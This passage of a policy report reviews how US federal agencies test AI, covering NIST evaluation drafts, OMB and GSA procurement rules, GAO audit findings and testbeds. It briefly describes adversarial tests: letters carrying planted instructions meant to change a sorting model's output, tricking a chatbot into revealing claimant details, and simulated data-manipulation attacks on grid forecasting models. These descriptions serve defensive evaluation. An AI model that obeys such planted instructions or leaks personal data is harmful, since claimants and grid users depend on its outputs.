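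External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and times. Volunteers may like AI more than their colleagues do. A one-day study doesn't show how people gain skill with practice or stop checking the model's work once they trust it. Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was already available when METR published its pilot on Fable 5. By the time an agency finishes a year-long trial, it may no longer be able to buy the model it tested. It should therefore keep the claims, the marking scheme and the analysis code, so that the next trial takes weeks rather than a year.

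### Building a set of tests from an organization's own goals

Many agencies need several kinds of test at once. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own assessments, along with a worked example and practical guidance. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The method is for organizations in general and applies to every type of AI, from older statistical systems to agents. NIST released the first draft, numbered NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026, and the comment period ran until 6 October.

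A finished TEVV-Athlon consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. On a natural reading, an event is an occasion for testing, such as a benchmark run or a trial in the office, and a tool is an instrument such as a questionnaire. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

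1. Articulate and organize. The organization states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for its decision.

In the first stage, the benefits office might write that every urgent claim should reach a caseworker within one working day. This is a better starting point than "sort the mail accurately", because it describes what claimants need and leaves open whether the model helps. In the second stage, the office could turn the objective into a plan like this:

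| What the office wants to know | What it measures | How it tests this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model recognize urgent claims? | Share of urgent claims missed | Benchmark of 200 old letters |
| Can a sender manipulate it? | Share of planted instructions that change the category | Adversarial session |
| Do clerks notice its mistakes? | Share of wrong suggestions that clerks correct | Two-week trial with ten clerks |
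| Do urgent claims arrive sooner? | Hours from mailroom to caseworker | The same trial, with half the mail sorted the old way |

A benchmark report usually lacks the last stage. The model missed 5 of 40 urgent claims in the benchmark. If clerks corrected four out of five such mistakes in the trial, the office would miss about 1 in 40. That might be no worse than the clerks manage on their own, in which case the office could accept a model that looked unsafe in the benchmark. But the clerks knew they were in a trial, and people check more carefully when someone is watching. In a busy week in January, they could correct far fewer of the model's mistakes.

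Marks, an adviser on governance and risk, points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A supplier that knows the office's pass mark will train its model to reach it. According to Marks, NIST addresses this by combining several complementary methods and including tests in real conditions. A supplier would find it harder to tune a model for all four rows of the office's plan than for one benchmark.

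NIST (2025) itself tried such a combination in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which used model testing, red-teaming and field testing together. NIST combined the resulting expert judgments and users' impressions in "measurement trees", which summarize many separate results. The pilot is good evidence that an organization with NIST's expertise can do this, but weaker evidence that a benefits office can, or that the combined result predicts how a system will perform after release.

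The draft's flexibility also means that if two agencies build different TEVV-Athlons for the same letter-sorting product, neither can use the other's results. This conflicts with the Action Plan's fifth action, under which metrics should be "interoperable". NIST could reduce the conflict by publishing a few standard events that agencies could add to their own, such as a fixed way to test for planted instructions. Each agency would still decide what mattered most.

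### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover next year's mail or the supplier's next update. NIST AI 800-4, published in the first half of 2026, covers the monitoring of deployed systems. According to NIST's summary, it uses workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to identify current practices and challenges. A systematic review searches the published literature by fixed rules, as Bean and colleagues did for benchmarks. Workshops can add what people have learned on the job but never published, though the people who attend are probably the ones who take monitoring seriously. Combining the two methods is a sensible way to survey a young field, but findings about practices and challenges don't establish how many letters an agency should check or when it should switch a system off.

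Those decisions take some arithmetic even in the benefits office, where monitoring looks easy. Suppose a clerk checks 50 random letters a month. At 92 percent accuracy, the clerk should find about four mistakes. If the office investigates whenever there are eight or more, it would have a false alarm about once every two years. If accuracy fell to 80 percent, the office would have a four in five chance of detecting the drop in the first month. If accuracy fell only to 88 percent, which means 50 percent more mistakes, the chance would be one in four each month. To detect the smaller drop more reliably, the office would need a larger sample or a rule that adds up mistakes over several months.

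Errors on urgent claims are even harder to track. About ten of the 50 letters will be urgent, and the model will misplace one or two of them in a typical month, which is too few to reveal a trend. Checking more of the letters the model marked as urgent won't help, because the ones it missed are in other categories. The clerk also has to sort each letter before seeing the model's category, since people tend to agree with a suggestion already on the screen.

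When an agency finds a fault, it may be unclear who has to act on it. If a supplier's update causes the model to file urgent claims as complaints, the office knows about the harm, but the supplier has the technical records. NIST held a workshop on such incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and announced the resulting report, NIST IR 8621, in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. NIST also plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incident response. For now, an agency would do well to settle these points in its contract with the supplier.

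The announcement attributes the report to a "federal directive" and links that phrase to the Action Plan. The plan contains only recommendations, so the wording is a small sign that NIST staff treat them more like instructions.

### The zero draft of a testing standard

NIST guidelines are government publications, but technical standards in the United States usually come from private bodies, in which companies, researchers and public agencies agree on a text. The process is slow, and small organizations often can't afford to send people to years of meetings. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to speed up AI standards and widen participation. It chose the first two topics, testing and the documentation of models and datasets, based on outside suggestions.

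A zero draft is a text written before a standards body begins its own first draft. NIST collects public comments, writes as complete a draft as it can, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST is then only one participant, and the body's members can rewrite the text, vote on it and publish it, or take no action. If they publish it, the standard remains voluntary, but it would carry more weight with agencies than most NIST guidelines. Under a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, federal agencies must use such consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

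NIST released a detailed outline of the testing standard in 2025. It described a general framework to help practitioners choose suitable tests for a particular system. One appendix would contain worked examples, and another would summarize current methods, including technical methods and methods for studying people and institutions. NIST also wrote that organizations need proper governance for AI, security, privacy and information technology before they can choose tests well. This is true, but agencies that already have such governance are likely to need the standard less than most.

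TechNet's *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025), from an association of technology executives, praised NIST for offering a framework instead of "mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". TechNet's members include leading AI developers, who would have to follow any prescribed method, so they could be expected to prefer a framework. Their preference has some merit because fixed methods become outdated quickly. But a framework that accepts any reasonable test makes it easy for a supplier to choose one that flatters its product, unless the standard also has rules for reporting.

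It is unclear how much the text has progressed since the outline. A finished zero draft would only be the starting point for the standards body's own work, so agencies shouldn't expect a published standard soon.

### Whether an agency could use these documents

The table adds NIST's benchmark documents and a draft on attacks to the ones above, with their status in early December 2026.

| Kind of test | NIST document | Status |
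| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated benchmarks | AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March |
| Statistics for benchmark scores | AI 800-3 | Final |
| Uplift studies | SP 2400-801 | Draft, comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| Custom sets of tests | AI 200-2 | Draft, comments closed in October |
| Adversarial testing | SP 2400-102 | Draft, comments open until 18 December |
| Monitoring after release | AI 800-4 | Report on practices and challenges |
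| Testing in general | Zero draft of a standard | Outline from 2025 |

All the documents in the table on how to plan or run a test are still drafts or outlines. The only one marked final explains how to analyze results. An agency can use a draft, but a procurement lawyer will hesitate to cite one in a contract.

Adversarial testing has less guidance than it appears to have in the table. SP 2400-102 classifies attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and ways to limit the damage. NIST (2026) says it is meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. A tester could use it as a list of attacks to try, but it doesn't explain how to decide who should attack a system and for how long, or how to report the result. Guidance on monitoring has a similar gap. The White House had also asked for a guide to testing whether a system complies with a particular law, and none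 of these documents provides one.

An agency without specialists could do parts of this. The first and last stages of a TEVV-Athlon mostly require knowledge of the work, which the benefits office has. A manager could also already ask a supplier the four questions Marks suggests for people who have to rely on a test report: what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measures, which assumptions affected the results, and what they left untested.

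The middle stages require more staff time and expertise. The office's uplift study would take 64 caseworkers away from their claims for a day and a half each, including half a day for the pretest, or 96 working days in total. It would also need someone who can calculate statistical power and adjust for a pretest. A mistake in that work could waste all 96 days, and nobody in the office might notice.

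More documents alone won't solve this. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, collated more than 1,200 resources for organizations that adopt AI, because nobody had written a comprehensive guide to the material. Their research center, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees useful work getting lost in the volume. NIST's seven documents use three numbering schemes, and a newcomer would have trouble telling which to read first.

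A small agency would get more from a finished example it could copy, including the claims, the marking scheme, the code and a sample report. NIST AI 200-2 already contains one example, and the zero draft would add others. The NIST AI Consortium, whose six task groups work on AI measurement science and evaluation, could produce more. A large benefits agency could also run the uplift study once and publish its materials, so smaller offices would only have to repeat the parts that depend on their own rules and staff.

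## How federal agencies test the AI they buy and use

Federal agencies don't have to follow any of NIST's testing documents, but they must test some of the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and programs, set the current rules on 3 April 2025, almost four months before the Action Plan. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers the use of AI, and a companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying it. A 2020 law required OMB to issue M-25-21. OMB wrote its rules as requirements, whereas the Action Plan makes recommendations.

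On the White House list of OMB memoranda, as of July 2026, only one later memorandum has AI in its title. That is M-26-04 of December 2025, which adds to the buying rules. Together with a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, the three memoranda cover an AI system from the first idea to daily use:

| Stage | What the agency does | Rule | Strength |
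| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Decides whether the use is likely to be "high-impact" | M-25-22 | Expected for all AI purchases |
| Choosing a supplier | Tests the products on offer | M-25-22 | Encouraged |
| Choosing a supplier | Collects the supplier's documents on its language model | M-26-04 | Required for language models |
| Before use | Tests the system and assesses its impact | M-25-21 | Required if high-impact |
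| In use | Monitors the system, with periodic human review | M-25-21 | Required if high-impact |
| After a supplier's update | Tests the new model | GSA clause | A right of the buyer |

### Which systems an agency must test

An AI use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions on applications for federal benefits.

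Suppose the benefits office belongs to a federal agency. The model that advises caseworkers on claims is presumed to be high-impact. The letter-sorting model is a borderline case, because misfiling a letter can delay a claim for weeks but doesn't reject it. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary of the reasons.

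If the use is high-impact, the office must test the system before using it, and the testing must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". The office must also write an impact assessment that covers expected benefits, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The other duties cover monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

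OMB anticipated that suppliers would often not share their models and training data. In that case, the agency can query the system and observe its answers, or give its test data to the supplier and get the results back. The second option is much worse, because the office could no longer use its 200 letters as a secret test and the supplier would be evaluating its own system. It also conflicts with M-25-22, which says that an agency's data for independent evaluations should be inaccessible to the supplier and as close as possible to the data in real use. An office that wants to satisfy both memoranda should run the test itself.

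OMB doesn't specify a sample size, pass mark or margin of error for pre-deployment tests. A careless office could test a system on 20 easy letters and record that as its pre-deployment test. Following NIST's draft benchmark practices would prevent most of the mistakes in such a test, but an agency can meet OMB's requirement without consulting them.

The chief AI officer can grant two formal exceptions to the minimum practices. The first is for pilots "of limited scale and duration", although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. This is reasonable, since a two-week trial with ten clerks is itself a test, but OMB doesn't define "limited". The second is a waiver for any requirement that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every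 year that the waiver is still valid.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met these requirements, and they must safely stop using any that don't. The memorandum excludes national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from its testing rules. It creates no rights for the public, so claimants can't use it to challenge a decision on the grounds that the agency skipped the test.

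### When a person makes the final decision

The phrase "a principal basis" is probably the most important limit on required testing. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that these include writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer. Agencies would therefore not have to test AI tools for these tasks before using them, even though OMB lists hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

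OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI system's work, the official's review justifies the decision. OPM concedes that human oversight doesn't automatically exempt a system. OMB had said the same and also warned that AI can create risks even if it "merely informs" a decision.

OPM's conclusion is sensible for job announcements, because a manager can read and correct a draft in ten minutes and a full impact assessment would be a waste of time. Evaluating applicants is different, because an AI summary or recommendation can have a large effect on who gets the job even if an official signs the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step but called applicant evaluation its "most striking example".

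An agency can measure whether officials review the evidence independently. In the benefits office's uplift study, some caseworkers followed the model's bad advice. A hiring manager with 300 applications and an AI-generated ranking may do the same. The agency would have to test how its staff use the tool before it could know whether the exemption from testing applies.

Agencies apply this reasoning well beyond hiring. According to Anex-Ries, they have often concluded in their public inventories of AI uses that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. The benefits office could make the same argument about its letter-sorting model, because a clerk confirms every category.

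### Tests during a purchase

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), M-25-22 adds that agencies buying AI should bring together people with technical, legal and program expertise, include testing requirements in contracts, and be able to monitor a system throughout its life. OMB encourages agencies to test products before they award a contract. That is the best time to test, because an agency that finds a fault can still choose another supplier.

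OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The rule applies whether or not the use is high-impact, but it doesn't cover national security systems or models that agencies get under a free, open-source license.

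To check this, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user instructions, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, and for benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty. Agencies must make payment conditional on meeting the relevant requirements, and can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

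The benefits office's letter-sorting supplier therefore has to hand over a model card, even if nobody has to test whether the model can sort letters. Most of the evidence also comes from the supplier, which has an interest in good results. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's pricing and contracting office had also sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles.

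GSA's March 2026 draft contract clause on AI went further, giving the government the right to benchmark a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). A supplier can't train its model for a test it hasn't seen, but if it fails, it also can't check whether the test was sound. Industry objected to the draft on other grounds too, and in June GSA narrowed the clause to contractors that use language models to process government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

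GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulation, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). For testing, the clause is most useful when a supplier replaces its model. It combines advance notice of the change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The benefits office could rerun its 200 letters on the new model while the old one was still sorting the mail. With notice alone, it would learn about any new faults from its claimants.

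### USAi and the agreement with CAISI

An agency that uses a language model only for office work may never buy one. According to MeriTalk, GSA runs USAi, a secure cloud platform where federal employees can use AI to chat, write code and summarize documents, and where agencies can try out models. USAi offers models from several suppliers, so GSA's tests can inform decisions at many agencies.

In March 2026, GSA and CAISI agreed to work together on those tests. GSA does the evaluating, while CAISI supplies software tools and advice on methods. The agreement has four parts:

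- evaluating advanced AI models for USAi;
- choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores;
- hands-on testing in real federal workflows;
- guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use to assess AI for their own missions.

The workflow tests could be the most valuable part, because the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work varies widely by task. For example, GSA could have ten contract officers summarize real bids with and without a model and check what the summaries left out. The guidelines and checklists are meant for agencies, so they are closer to what the White House requested in the plan's first action than NIST's general drafts are. GSA cited the Action Plan in its announcement.

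USAi is operating, but the evidence that GSA and CAISI have delivered the other parts of their agreement is much weaker. The Wilson Center did not mention any resulting guidelines, checklists or workflow results in its August audit, and it is unclear whether GSA and NIST had published any by December. They may have given them to agencies privately, which would help USAi's users but not a supplier or researcher who wanted to check the methods.

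GSA was also running its own tests for USAi. Its officials told GAO that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They also said they were testing the reliability of several products before awarding contracts longer than one year. This is the best available evidence that a federal agency uses evaluations to decide what to buy. However, the GAO report doesn't include the tests or the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests would distinguish real differences between models from chance.

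### What the auditors found

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results don't represent all federal purchases.

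None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, although under M-25-22 agencies should share such lessons through an online repository that GSA runs. Officials said their agencies' policies didn't require collecting them, and GAO confirmed this.

The most detailed case of a decision based on performance comes from VA. The department had hired a company to build the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses so that it could alert crisis responders. VA retired the system in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Comparing the system with existing tools was a sound way to decide, since an office that looked only at accuracy might have bought it.

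But VA officials didn't document the lessons, even though the department has several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. The teams behind those purchases would want to know how many at-risk veterans SoKat identified whom the existing tools had missed, and how many false alarms it caused. GAO doesn't report either figure or explain how VA compared SoKat with the existing tools.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, had a similar problem with a model that assessed storm damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that did not resemble its training images. They told the supplier but did not document these issues for other FEMA staff, who might use the same contract after a disaster in another part of the country. FEMA later extended its work with the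 supplier for 12 months. By February 2026, DHS had retired the model, and GAO gives no reason.

Contracts can also make testing difficult. To meet a deadline, another FEMA team used an existing contract to buy a system for drafting disaster plans, but the contract's terms didn't let the team require the supplier to test the system after the award. Officials in the Maven program, which uses AI to find potential military targets in images, found that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold suppliers accountable. They now add performance measures to new contracts and have given several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

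Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed (the four above and the Department of Commerce) said they had trouble choosing test methods and getting access to technical experts. On a VA project to help process benefits claims, the team struggled to decide how to compare suppliers' bids. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet.

GAO's main finding may be partly out of date because it describes policies in effect in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, and DHS planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

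### Testing for compliance with existing law

The White House wanted agencies to have guidelines for testing "compliance with existing law" as well as performance. OMB's M-25-21 requires impact assessments to cover potential effects on privacy and civil rights, along with plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for effects that may break the law. But OMB doesn't specify which tests would reveal these effects or how large a difference between groups would be concerning.

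The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in federal agencies' own programs. To test for it, the benefits office could submit each of its 200 letters with and without a sentence that mentions a disability irrelevant to the claim. If the category changes for 10 letters, the office should then submit the original letters twice to see how often the category changes without the added sentence. If it changes for 8 letters, the sentence probably makes little difference. If it changes for none, the office should check how the categories of the 10 letters changed and whether any of those letters were urgent.

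A model can also ignore every mention of disability and still work worse for disabled people, for instance because some of them dictate letters with software that makes unusual errors. Suppose the model misplaces 12 percent of their letters and 6 percent of everyone else's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, the office needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.06² ≈ 353

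letters from each group. If only 30 of its 200 letters come from disabled claimants, it would expect about four errors in that group and ten in the other, which is far too few to draw a conclusion. The office also has to know which claimants are disabled. Its claim files may record this, but they may not record race or religion, and collecting such details for a test creates a privacy problem.

Neither result settles the legal question. A lawyer would want to know why the gap exists and whether the office could easily have avoided it, for example by sending dictated letters straight to a clerk. The test provides evidence for that discussion, and repeating it after the fix would help show whether the fix worked.

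Compliance with privacy law is harder to test. For a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, the office could add invented claimants to the records and check whether anyone can trick the chatbot into revealing their details. But the office also needs contract terms, access records and audits, because questioning the chatbot can't show whether the supplier keeps the letters or trains other models on them. OMB recommends contracts that bar suppliers from using government data to train commercial products without the agency's permission, and it tells agencies to draw on their privacy impact assessments where relevant.

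OMB's most specific advice on bias testing concerns politics. In M-26-04, OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a supplier's bias test. The same method works for disability, race or sex. OMB or NIST could explain the method in a short guide with a few worked examples, which would cover part of what the White House asked for.

### Why the public record is so thin

One explanation for the lack of published tests is that agencies don't test. Testing is required only for high-impact uses, and OPM's reading of "principal basis" excludes many systems that influence decisions. Agencies also lack experts, and some have contracts that make testing difficult. GAO found that suppliers sometimes add AI that the agency didn't request. For instance, GSA got a chatbot with its software for tracking building maintenance. Agencies are unlikely to have planned tests for AI features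 they never asked for.

The other explanation is that agencies test their AI but don't publish the results. OMB requires them to publish inventories of their AI uses, compliance plans, and summaries of any waivers and any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. But its memo M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish the tests or the impact assessments, and the Department of Defense doesn't even have to list its individual uses. Agencies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting claimants' medical details and keeping test questions from suppliers, but they could still publish a summary of their methods and error rates.

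GAO's cases support the second explanation better, at least for large programs. VA judged that SoKat wasn't worth its cost, FEMA staff found weaknesses in the damage model, and GSA and the Maven team were testing products before making larger commitments. But GAO chose some agencies for their relatively mature AI programs, so testing is probably less common elsewhere. For ordinary office tools that no agency classes as high-impact, the first explanation seems more likely.

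The VA and FEMA cases also suggest that agencies sometimes learn how well a system works without keeping a useful record. If so, publishing more documents would not be enough, because some don't exist. Another reason for the lack of visible use of CAISI's model reports, according to the Wilson Center, is that the AI industry itself is confused about how relevant benchmarks are. An official who doesn't know what a score means for her office has little reason to cite it.

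Congress or an agency's inspector general could find out which explanation is right. Agencies were supposed to have documented their compliance for every high-impact system by April 2026, so an auditor could request the pre-deployment tests for 50 such systems and count how many the agencies produce. Reading the tests would take longer but would also show whether an agency had tested its system on 20 easy letters or 200 realistic ones.

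## Testbeds for trying AI in farming, transport and health care

The Action Plan's fourth action asks the Department of Energy and NSF to invest in "secure, real-world settings" where researchers can pilot AI systems and then bring them to market. It is for teams that can't test a system in their own workplace, as the benefits office can with its mail. For example, a university team whose program tells farmers how much fertilizer to spread has no farm to test it on, and few farmers would risk a harvest on untried software.

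Testing and selling are compatible goals unless a trial goes badly, when buyers want to hear about the failure and the developer may prefer that they don't. In a separate action on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI tools with a regulator's cooperation, the White House expected participants to commit to "open sharing of data and results", but it attached no such condition to the testbeds.

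### NSF's planning grants

NSF had launched a program of this kind in 2024, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The program aimed to add the computing, live data and staff that AI researchers need to existing research sites, such as test farms and driving tracks. In its call for proposals, *Planning Grants to Create Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Ready Test Beds*, NSF wrote that AI tests often used "an inadequate number of samples" and covered few kinds of use. It wanted "living labs" where researchers could also study privacy, fairness and harm to communities.

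The grants pay only for planning. A team could ask for up to $200,000 over two years to recruit partners, collect pilot data and work out who would run the testbed. Proposals were due on 13 November 2024, and NSF did not promise to fund any full testbed afterwards.

Brooks (2025), in *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds*, reported the awards on 7 August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan came out. They totaled just over $2 million, enough for about ten full-sized grants. NSF said that the awards implemented a priority from the plan, but the universities had submitted their proposals eight months before the plan existed. In its headlines, NSF also changed the testbeds' stated purpose from "advance safety and security" in 2024 to "accelerate U.S. leadership" in 2025. The plan may still have helped the program survive, since NSF could easily have dropped a program that began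 under a revoked order.

NSF's announcement described four projects:

- Rutgers University is planning to add AI to COSMOS, a wireless network testbed in West Harlem.
- Cornell University wants to try out farm AI at its agricultural testbed.
- The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, is designing a testbed for disaster response that uses robots and sensors.
- The University of Michigan will extend Mcity, its test site for self-driving vehicles.

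Other awards covered hurricane forecasting and local government. Colorado State University received $198,769 through NSF's *Planning the Expansion of NOAA's Hurricane and Ocean Testbed* to prepare a federal hurricane testbed for AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has tried out new forecasting tools there since 2021, but the testbed lacks the computing and staff to test AI models. The benefits office would probably learn most from NSF's *Testbed for Optimization of Municipal Governments*, a plan for studying how local governments deliver services. Michigan's part of the grant is $102,399.

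### A farm testbed, from plan to trial

A team based in Ames, Iowa, received $200,000 to plan AI-AgARENA, which would link research sites in Iowa, Arizona and Ohio. According to NSF, the grant runs from August 2025 to July 2027. The three institutions already have drones, robots, field sensors and wireless networks. The team wants to connect them through CyVerse, an existing data platform, so that researchers could run the same AI system with different crops, soils and climates.

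University researchers, companies and government agencies could all use the testbed to try systems that measure plants from images, drive farm machines, coordinate several robots or simulate a growing crop. The project is meant to provide "validation" and "benchmarking", but its description doesn't name an outcome such as harvest or fertilizer use. By July 2027, the team is due to produce an implementation plan, some prototypes and a list of priorities, none of which will show whether a particular AI system works on a farm.

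Suppose the testbed is eventually built and a company brings its fertilizer program to be tested. At each site, researchers mark out ten pairs of neighboring plots. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide which plot follows the program and which the farm's usual plan. Neighboring plots have similar soil, so pairing them removes much of the variation unrelated to the program. The researchers decide in advance to measure both fertilizer use and harvest, because the program could save fertilizer by giving the crop too little.

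Harvests hold steady, and the program cuts fertilizer use by 4 percent in Iowa, 10 percent in Ohio and 16 percent in Arizona, an average of 10 percent. The precision of that average as an estimate for farms in general depends mainly on the number of sites, just as the margin of error for the 200 benefits questions depended mainly on the number of questions. Adding plots at the same three sites wouldn't remove the differences between sites.

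The three site results have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the standard error is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. With only three sites, a 95 percent interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, instead of the usual 1.96. That interval runs from −5 to 25 percent, so the researchers can't conclude from the trial that the program saves fertilizer on farms in general. Twelve sites with the same spread would give an interval of about 6 to 14 percent.

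An Arizona farmer would still learn a lot from the Arizona result. But it covers only one season, and the result could differ in a year with a wet spring.

### The Department of Energy's testbed and its larger science programs

The Department of Energy's closest match to the plan is the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which it opened with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in April 2026. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) credits the Action Plan but mistakenly calls it an executive order.

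Mjölnir tests AI models that help to plan and run the electricity grid. A utility or supplier uploads its model and chooses from a set of simulated attacks. For example, an attacker might alter the data going into a demand-forecasting model so that it predicts low demand on an evening when a peak is coming. The testbed measures how easily an attacker can manipulate the model or extract private data from it, and how well the model handles failures. Because the testbed can run the same attacks on every model, a utility can compare two products before buying one. Grid operators, national laboratories and research institutions can also use the testbed.

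This is a real evaluation service for a sector where mistakes are expensive. But Mjölnir is a software platform, so it tests the model outside the control room. In practice, a grid operator might notice that the forecast looks wrong and ignore it, or might trust it during a busy shift. The department hasn't announced any plan to publish results, and suppliers would probably object to a public list of their products' weaknesses. The department could publish averages for each type of attack without naming products.

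The Department of Energy also uses "testbed" for experimental computers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated machines at seven national laboratories, where researchers compare new chips and sometimes red-team AI models. The description still refers to the US AI Safety Institute, so these testbeds predate the Action Plan. They are useful for computing research, but researchers can't learn how an AI system will behave on a farm by comparing chips.

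Much larger sums go to AI for science. The department has announced $293 million for 26 research challenges under the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for speeding up discovery with AI. *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes one project, a $14.2 million model that Brookhaven National Laboratory is building to simulate new demands on the grid. Someone could later test the model on Mjölnir.

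NSF's testbeds are easy to confuse with another of its programs, a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The Wilson Center mentions the two together, but the network falls under a different recommendation in the plan, on automated laboratories. NSF's $380 million share of the network's funding is almost 200 times what it awarded for testbed planning.

### Health care

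Both the White House and NSF's 2024 call named health care delivery as a possible field for testbeds. But none of the four projects in NSF's announcement is in health care, and neither NSF nor the Department of Energy appears to have opened a health care testbed since. NSF didn't describe every award, so the others may include a plan for one.

NSF does fund health AI in other ways. The University of Florida (2026) is a partner in a new $21.5 million institute that will develop AI to adapt rehabilitation to each patient. NSF's *IUCRC Planning Grant* gave the University of Louisiana at Lafayette $19,999 to plan a research center on health AI, starting three weeks before the Action Plan. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is not one of the two agencies the White House named, has invited proposals to move prototype AI tools toward clinical use. These tools combine medical images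 with other patient data. All three efforts mainly develop technology, although the HHS projects would have to include some testing.

A health care testbed would need many more sites than a farm one. Suppose researchers want to test an AI tool that decides which patients a clinic should see first. The same nurses handle the whole queue, so they can't use the tool for half of the patients and ignore it for the rest. The researchers have to randomly assign whole clinics to use the tool or not. But patients at the same clinic share staff and a neighborhood, so their results tend to be alike. If a trial has 100 patients in each of ten clinics, and the correlation between results at the same clinic is only 0.05, it is about as informative as a trial with 168 independent patients (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05)).

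The table compares the main projects.

| Project | Start | Main product | Published test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF planning grants | Call in 2024, grants from August 2025 | Plans and prototypes for testbeds | None apparent so far |
| Mjölnir | Opened April 2026 | Security tests of energy models | None announced |
| Energy Department's computing testbeds | Before the plan | Research on chips and software, some red-teaming | Research papers |
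| Genesis Mission grid project | After the plan | A new AI model | Not a testing project |
| NSF rehabilitation institute | 2026 | New AI for patient care | Too early |

Only Mjölnir is both newer than the plan and set up mainly to evaluate AI systems.

### What field trials can and can't show

Field trials address the complaint that benchmark scores predict real performance poorly, because they measure the results people care about. In the fertilizer trial, these are the bushels harvested and the bags of fertilizer used. Field trials can also expose problems that benchmark designers didn't anticipate, such as a muddy camera or a driver who switches the system off. The Department of Transportation runs small pilots to look for such problems, observing how AI tools interact with real users, vehicles and equipment.

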